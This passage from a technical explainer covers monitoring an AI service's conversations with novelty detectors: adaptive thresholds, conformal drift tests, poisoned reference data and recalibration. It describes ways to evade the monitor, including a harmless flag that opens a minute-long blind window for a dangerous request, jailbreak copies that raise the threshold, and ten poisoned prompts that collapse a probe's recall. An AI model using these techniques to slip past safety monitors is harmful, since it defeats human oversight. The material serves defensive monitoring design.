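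Separate thresholds work best here because one group's scores don't affect another group's threshold. However, they leave little protection in the new language, where an anomaly must score above 7.92 to be flagged. Adding reviewed examples to the fitted data should bring ordinary conversations in that language closer to the centre, and its threshold can then be lowered.

### A threshold that adjusts itself

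Online quantile tracking is a simple way to make a threshold follow the scores. It raises the threshold after too many flags and lowers it after too few:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,(\text{flags}_t - \text{target})$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the threshold on day $t$ and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 1,200 flags and a step size of 0.0001, a surplus of 1,000 flags raises the threshold by 0.1. The table applies the rule to the earlier attack wave of 5,000 true anomalies per day, which this time lasts five days.

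| Day | Threshold | Flags | True anomalies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, wave | 4.25 | 2,200 | 1,000 |
| 2, wave | 4.35 | 1,650 | 870 |
| 3, wave | 4.39 | 1,450 | 810 |
| 4, wave | 4.42 | 1,350 | 780 |
| 5, wave | 4.44 | 1,300 | 760 |
| 6, ordinary | 4.45 | 510 | 1.5 |
| 7, ordinary | 4.38 | 700 | 1.7 |

By the fifth day the queue looks almost normal, although the attack is as large as on the first day and recall has dropped from 20% to 15%. When the attack ends, the threshold is too high for ordinary traffic, so nearly 700 reviews go unused on the first quiet day.

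The detector can stop flagging copies of a single jailbreak entirely. If all 5,000 copies score exactly 4.6, the detector flags every one on the first day. The excess flags raise the threshold to 4.75, so it flags none of the copies on the next two days.

Adding up the rule's daily steps gives its guarantee:

$$\text{average flags} - \text{target} = \frac{\theta_{T+1} - \theta_1}{\eta\,T}$$

If the threshold ends a year within one unit of where it began, the average number of flags per day over that year is within 27 of the target. This holds for any scores, even ones an attacker chooses. But the guarantee covers only the number of flags, so a detector that ignored the scores and flagged every 8,333rd conversation would also satisfy it.

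Adaptive conformal inference, a method from the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, adjusts the permitted rate instead of the threshold:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

They designed it for prediction intervals, where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval misses the true outcome and 0 otherwise. In a novelty detector, a flag replaces a miss, and the detector flags conversations whose conformal p-value is at most $\alpha_t$. On the wave's first day, the flag rate is 0.022% against a target of 0.012%. If the service updates once a day with $\gamma = 0.5$, the next day's $\alpha_t$ is 0.012% + 0.5 × (0.012% − 0.022%), or 0.007%, which puts the toy threshold at 4.37.

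Updating $\alpha_t$ after every conversation is risky when the target is this low. With $\gamma = 0.001$, one flag lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.012% to about −0.088%. P-values can't be negative, so the detector flags nothing for the next 7,300 conversations, or about a minute. An attacker could trigger a flag with something odd but harmless, then send the dangerous request during that minute. Updating in daily or hourly batches avoids this.

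Both rules adjust the threshold when flags exceed the target, whether the cause is a new language or an attack. The service can reduce this problem by excluding confirmed true anomalies from the count. In the wave, about 1,200 of the first day's flags are false, so the threshold would then hardly move. This works only as fast as reviewers can confirm anomalies, and it doesn't help with those they fail to recognise.

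### Cleared flags that make anomalies look normal

Reviewers at the invented service clear nearly 1,200 flags a day. Adding those conversations to the data that define "familiar" seems sensible, so that similar ones stop raising flags. This works well for a new language, as the 20 Swahili examples showed.

Some cleared conversations, however, are true anomalies. At a hit rate of 70%, reviewers wrongly clear 0.6 anomalies a day, or about 220 a year, which is one in 2,000 cleared flags. The harm depends on the novelty score. With a nearest-neighbour distance, one wrongly cleared jailbreak is enough to make the detector miss later copies, because each copy then has a neighbour at almost zero distance.

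A Mahalanobis distance is less affected by anomalies added to the reference data. Suppose 50,000 conversations define the distance, with a variance of 1 in some direction, and one kind of anomaly lies 10 units out in that direction. Adding one example of that anomaly to the reference data leaves its distance at almost 10. Adding 220 raises the variance to about 1.43 and cuts the distance to 8.3. The distance falls slowly, but it falls most for the kinds of anomaly that reviewers miss most often.

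Cleared flags do more damage if the service also uses them to set the threshold. They all have high scores, so adding them to the reference set gives it a larger share of high scores than ordinary traffic has. Suppose the service starts with one day's scores and adds a month of cleared flags, 36,000 in all. The reference set then has about 37,200 scores above 4.25 instead of 1,200. The threshold that leaves 0.012% of the set above it rises to 4.99, and the service flags only about 39 conversations the next day. The service should therefore use cleared conversations to refit the distance, but set the threshold from a fresh sample of traffic.

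A few bad entries can ruin a small reference set. Shire and Kim used 1,000 harmless prompts to set a threshold that would flag about 1% of them, which put it at roughly the tenth-highest score. They then replaced ten of the prompts with the harmful ones that the probe scored highest. These became the top ten scores and raised the threshold so much that the probe caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. This was a deliberate worst case, but anomalies that reviewers wrongly clear also have high scores, because they were sent to review for scoring high.

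To limit the harm, the service can keep every version of the fitted data and the reference set, and record who admitted each conversation and why, so that engineers can restore an earlier version when someone discovers a mistake. It can also delay admission, perhaps by 30 days, to allow time for user reports and investigations to expose an anomaly that a reviewer cleared. A harmless new language will keep raising flags during the delay, so a temporary separate threshold for it is useful.

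Limiting each account to 12 high-scoring conversations in a day's reference set stops any one account from redefining what is normal. About 1,200 conversations in the set score above the threshold, so each account can contribute at most 1% of them. An attacker with many accounts can get around this limit, so it should also apply to groups of nearly identical conversations.

The last safeguard is to test each new version on known anomalies before it goes live. If the current version flags 40 of 200 and the proposed one flags 25, engineers should find out which additions to the fitted data caused the drop. The known anomalies must stay out of the fitted data, or the test will measure what the detector has memorized instead of how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. Since a few examples can be enough to update the detector, the service can add a few dozen cleared flags instead of thousands and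 have a second person read each one.

### Three methods that learn after deployment

Reviewers' labels can also adjust the detector directly. The method of Vishwakarma and colleagues keeps the novelty score and moves only the threshold. In the terms used here, where a higher score is stranger, it works like this:

1. People label every input until there are enough labels to set a threshold.
2. After that, they label every flagged input and a random share of the unflagged ones, 20% in the experiments.
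3. The method estimates what share of unfamiliar inputs each possible threshold would miss. An unfamiliar input from the 20% sample counts five times, as in a weighted audit.
4. It picks the highest threshold for which the estimate plus a safety margin is at most a chosen limit, such as 5%.

The margin shrinks as labels accumulate, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of unfamiliar inputs found, so the threshold starts out strict and gradually lets more inputs pass without review. Under the theorem, the share of unfamiliar inputs missed stays within the limit at all times, with a chosen probability, once enough of them have arrived. The paper calls this share the "false positive rate".

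The guarantee holds when familiar traffic changes or when unfamiliar inputs become more or less common, but it fails when the kind of unfamiliar input changes. To handle that case, the method estimates misses from a window of recent labels and signals a change if the estimate exceeds the limit by more than the margin. In tests on images, it kept misses at or below 5% while the data stayed the same. After the unfamiliar images changed, misses rose above 5% until the window reflected the change. With shorter windows, the method adapted sooner but sent more familiar images to reviewers. The experiments used a smaller, tuned margin instead of the one in the theorem.

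Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, also relearn the score. After people have identified enough unfamiliar inputs, every 100 at first and less often later, a small neural network learns to separate them from stored familiar ones. It minimises

$$-(\text{share of familiar inputs passed}) + \beta \times (\text{share of unfamiliar inputs missed})$$

where $\beta$ sets how heavily a miss counts. The new score replaces the old one only if it clearly passes more familiar inputs, and the earlier method then sets its threshold.

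In tests with unchanging data, this kept misses below 5%. When both methods started from the same standard score, it eventually let over 40% more familiar images pass without review than the fixed score. When the unfamiliar images changed to a kind closer to the familiar ones, misses temporarily exceeded the limit. The excess was at first larger than with the fixed score, because the new score had specialised in detecting the old kind. The proof covers a cautious variant that estimates misses only from labels collected after the latest score was trained, but the experiments used a version that reuses older labels.

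AdaptiveGuard, from Yang and colleagues, retrains the guard model itself. When an input's Mahalanobis distance exceeds the threshold, the system uses a technique called LoRA to update a small set of weights added to the model. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate on a new kind of jailbreak, while LlamaGuard needed four. AdaptiveGuard also learned ten kinds of attack in sequence and, when tested on each kind just after learning it, caught every test example. Its F1 score on familiar prompts, which combines precision and recall, stayed at about 85%.

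These results come without a guarantee, and the paper describes no step in which a person checks a flag before the update. That step was unnecessary in the test because every input used for the updates was a jailbreak that the detector had already flagged. But at the invented service, 599 of every 600 flagged inputs are harmless, so a guard model trained on every flagged input as an attack could soon treat greetings in Swahili as unsafe.

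The detector was also less selective than its 96.8% precision suggests. Yang and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores, which should flag 1% of familiar prompts. But the test had 1,050 jailbreaks and 954 familiar prompts, so 96.8% precision means the detector flagged about 3.5% of the familiar ones.

| Method | What changes | Who supplies labels | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
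| Vishwakarma and colleagues | The threshold | People, for all flags and a share of other inputs | A limit on misses while unfamiliar inputs stay the same |
| Yamada and colleagues | The score and the threshold | The same | The same, for a variant not used in the experiments |
| Yang and colleagues | The monitor | No reviewers described | None |

### A limit on misses is not a limit on reviews

The first two methods fix the share of misses and let the number of reviews vary, but the invented service has a fixed 1,200 reviews, so its share of misses has to vary instead.

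The initial phase, in which people must read every input, lasts much longer when anomalies are rare. In the experiments of Vishwakarma and colleagues, it lasted 1,770 inputs when 20% of them were unfamiliar and 14,167 when 2.5% were. In both cases, the method needed about 354 unfamiliar inputs before it could let anything pass unread. If the invented service counts its 10,000 daily benign novel conversations as unfamiliar, 354 arrive among about 354,000 conversations, which would take the team 295 days to read. If it counts only true anomalies, the team would have to read 354 million conversations, which would take about 800 years.

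The team still has more conversations than it can review. To miss only 5% of true anomalies in the toy example, the threshold must be about 1.77, and 2.1 million conversations a day score above it. Labelling 20% of the conversations below it adds another 1.6 million reviews a day. At a threshold high enough for the team to review every flag, the detector misses 80% of true anomalies.

A limit on misses suits a hospital where an expert can examine every doubtful scan and unfamiliar scans are fairly common. A large AI service could use these methods for a narrow, dangerous part of its traffic, such as large payments made by agents, if those cases are few enough to review. For the rest of its traffic, it can use the weighted sample and the change signal without the guarantee.

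### Detecting drift before the queue fills

A service can detect a shift in scores before thousands of flags accumulate by also tracking scores below the flagging threshold. Flags come from only the top 0.012% of scores, so most of the evidence of a shift is below the threshold. If 98.4% of conversations in the new language score above the level that 1% of familiar ones exceed, the share of all traffic above that level rises from 1% to 1.97%. That is an increase from about 4,200 conversations an hour to 8,200, far more than ordinary bursts would explain.

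Conformal test martingales turn such a count into a continuous test. The method bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. Each new conversation gets a conformal p-value against the earlier ones, with ties broken at random, so without drift the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Start with a capital of 1 and, for each conversation, multiply it by

$$g(p) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } p \le 0.01 \\ 0.98/0.99 & \text{if } p > 0.01 \end{cases}$$

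The average multiplier without drift is 0.01 × 2 + 0.98 = 1, so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality, a result from probability theory, then implies that the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Setting the alarm at 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, without requiring a fixed date for checking.

With the new language, 1.97% of conversations double the capital, at least until the new scores become part of the comparison. The capital grows by about 0.37% per conversation and reaches 100 after roughly 1,200 conversations, which takes 11 seconds at the service's full traffic. At MOOD's flag rate, flagged conversations in the new language alone would fill the day's 1,200 reviews in about 18 minutes.

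A test this fast also raises false alarms, because traffic at midnight differs from traffic at noon and the test will register that difference as drift. The service can compare each hour with the same hour in previous weeks and test a random sample. With 10,000 conversations a day, the alarm would take about three hours, which is still soon enough to prevent a week of overflowing queues.

A significant change may also be too small to matter to reviewers. For model updates, Shire and Kim propose a check that estimates the effect on the false-alarm rate. It runs stored harmless prompts through the old and new models, takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each set of scores, and compares the shares that a bell curve would place above the threshold $T$:

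$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models, and $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Suppose the old scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new ones have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.1. A threshold that flagged 1% under the old model flags 3.3% under the new one, so $G$ is 3.3. A threshold that flagged 0.012% now flags about 0.11%, nine times as many, which would give the invented service about 10,800 flags a day.

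Shire and Kim tested the check across many layers of the updated models. It caught 91.8% of the cases in which false alarms had at least doubled or halved, and correctly passed 89.8% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 1.9% of those cases. A standard test for any change in the distribution caught more of them, but passed only 54.3% of the others. At 0.012% the check relies on the bell curve far out in the tail, so it is better for deciding whether to hold back an update than for setting the new threshold.

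None of these tests can detect a change that doesn't affect the scores. Five thousand true anomalies among 10 million conversations hardly alter the body of the score distribution, so one kind of rare anomaly can replace another without any visible effect. Only seeds, audits and reviewers' findings can reveal such a change.

### When to recalibrate

Planned changes are easier to handle than unexpected ones. Before an update to the model or monitor goes live, engineers can refit the distance on stored conversations, retest the known anomalies and set a provisional threshold. Stored conversations contain the old model's replies, so engineers should set the threshold again after the first full day of live traffic. They can set a separate provisional threshold for a new product in the same way.

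When traffic changes gradually, it is reasonable to update the threshold weekly, using the latest full week of traffic. The threshold stays fixed between updates so that a flag means the same thing on Monday as on Friday. If the distance measure has not changed, the service should also record how many conversations would exceed last quarter's threshold, because small weekly increases can add up to a large loss of recall that no single update reveals.

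If the flag rate unexpectedly doubles, reviewers can read a random sample of 50 of the extra flags before anyone changes the threshold. If nearly all are harmless and share a cause, such as a new language, that group needs its own threshold and a few reviewed examples. If even two or three are true anomalies, that is at least 20 times the usual rate of one in 600, and the threshold should stay where it is while the service brings in more reviewers or uses its rules for a full queue. A sudden drop in flags should be checked too, because the Mistral update that cut false alarms to one-eighteenth also let through most of the harmful prompts.
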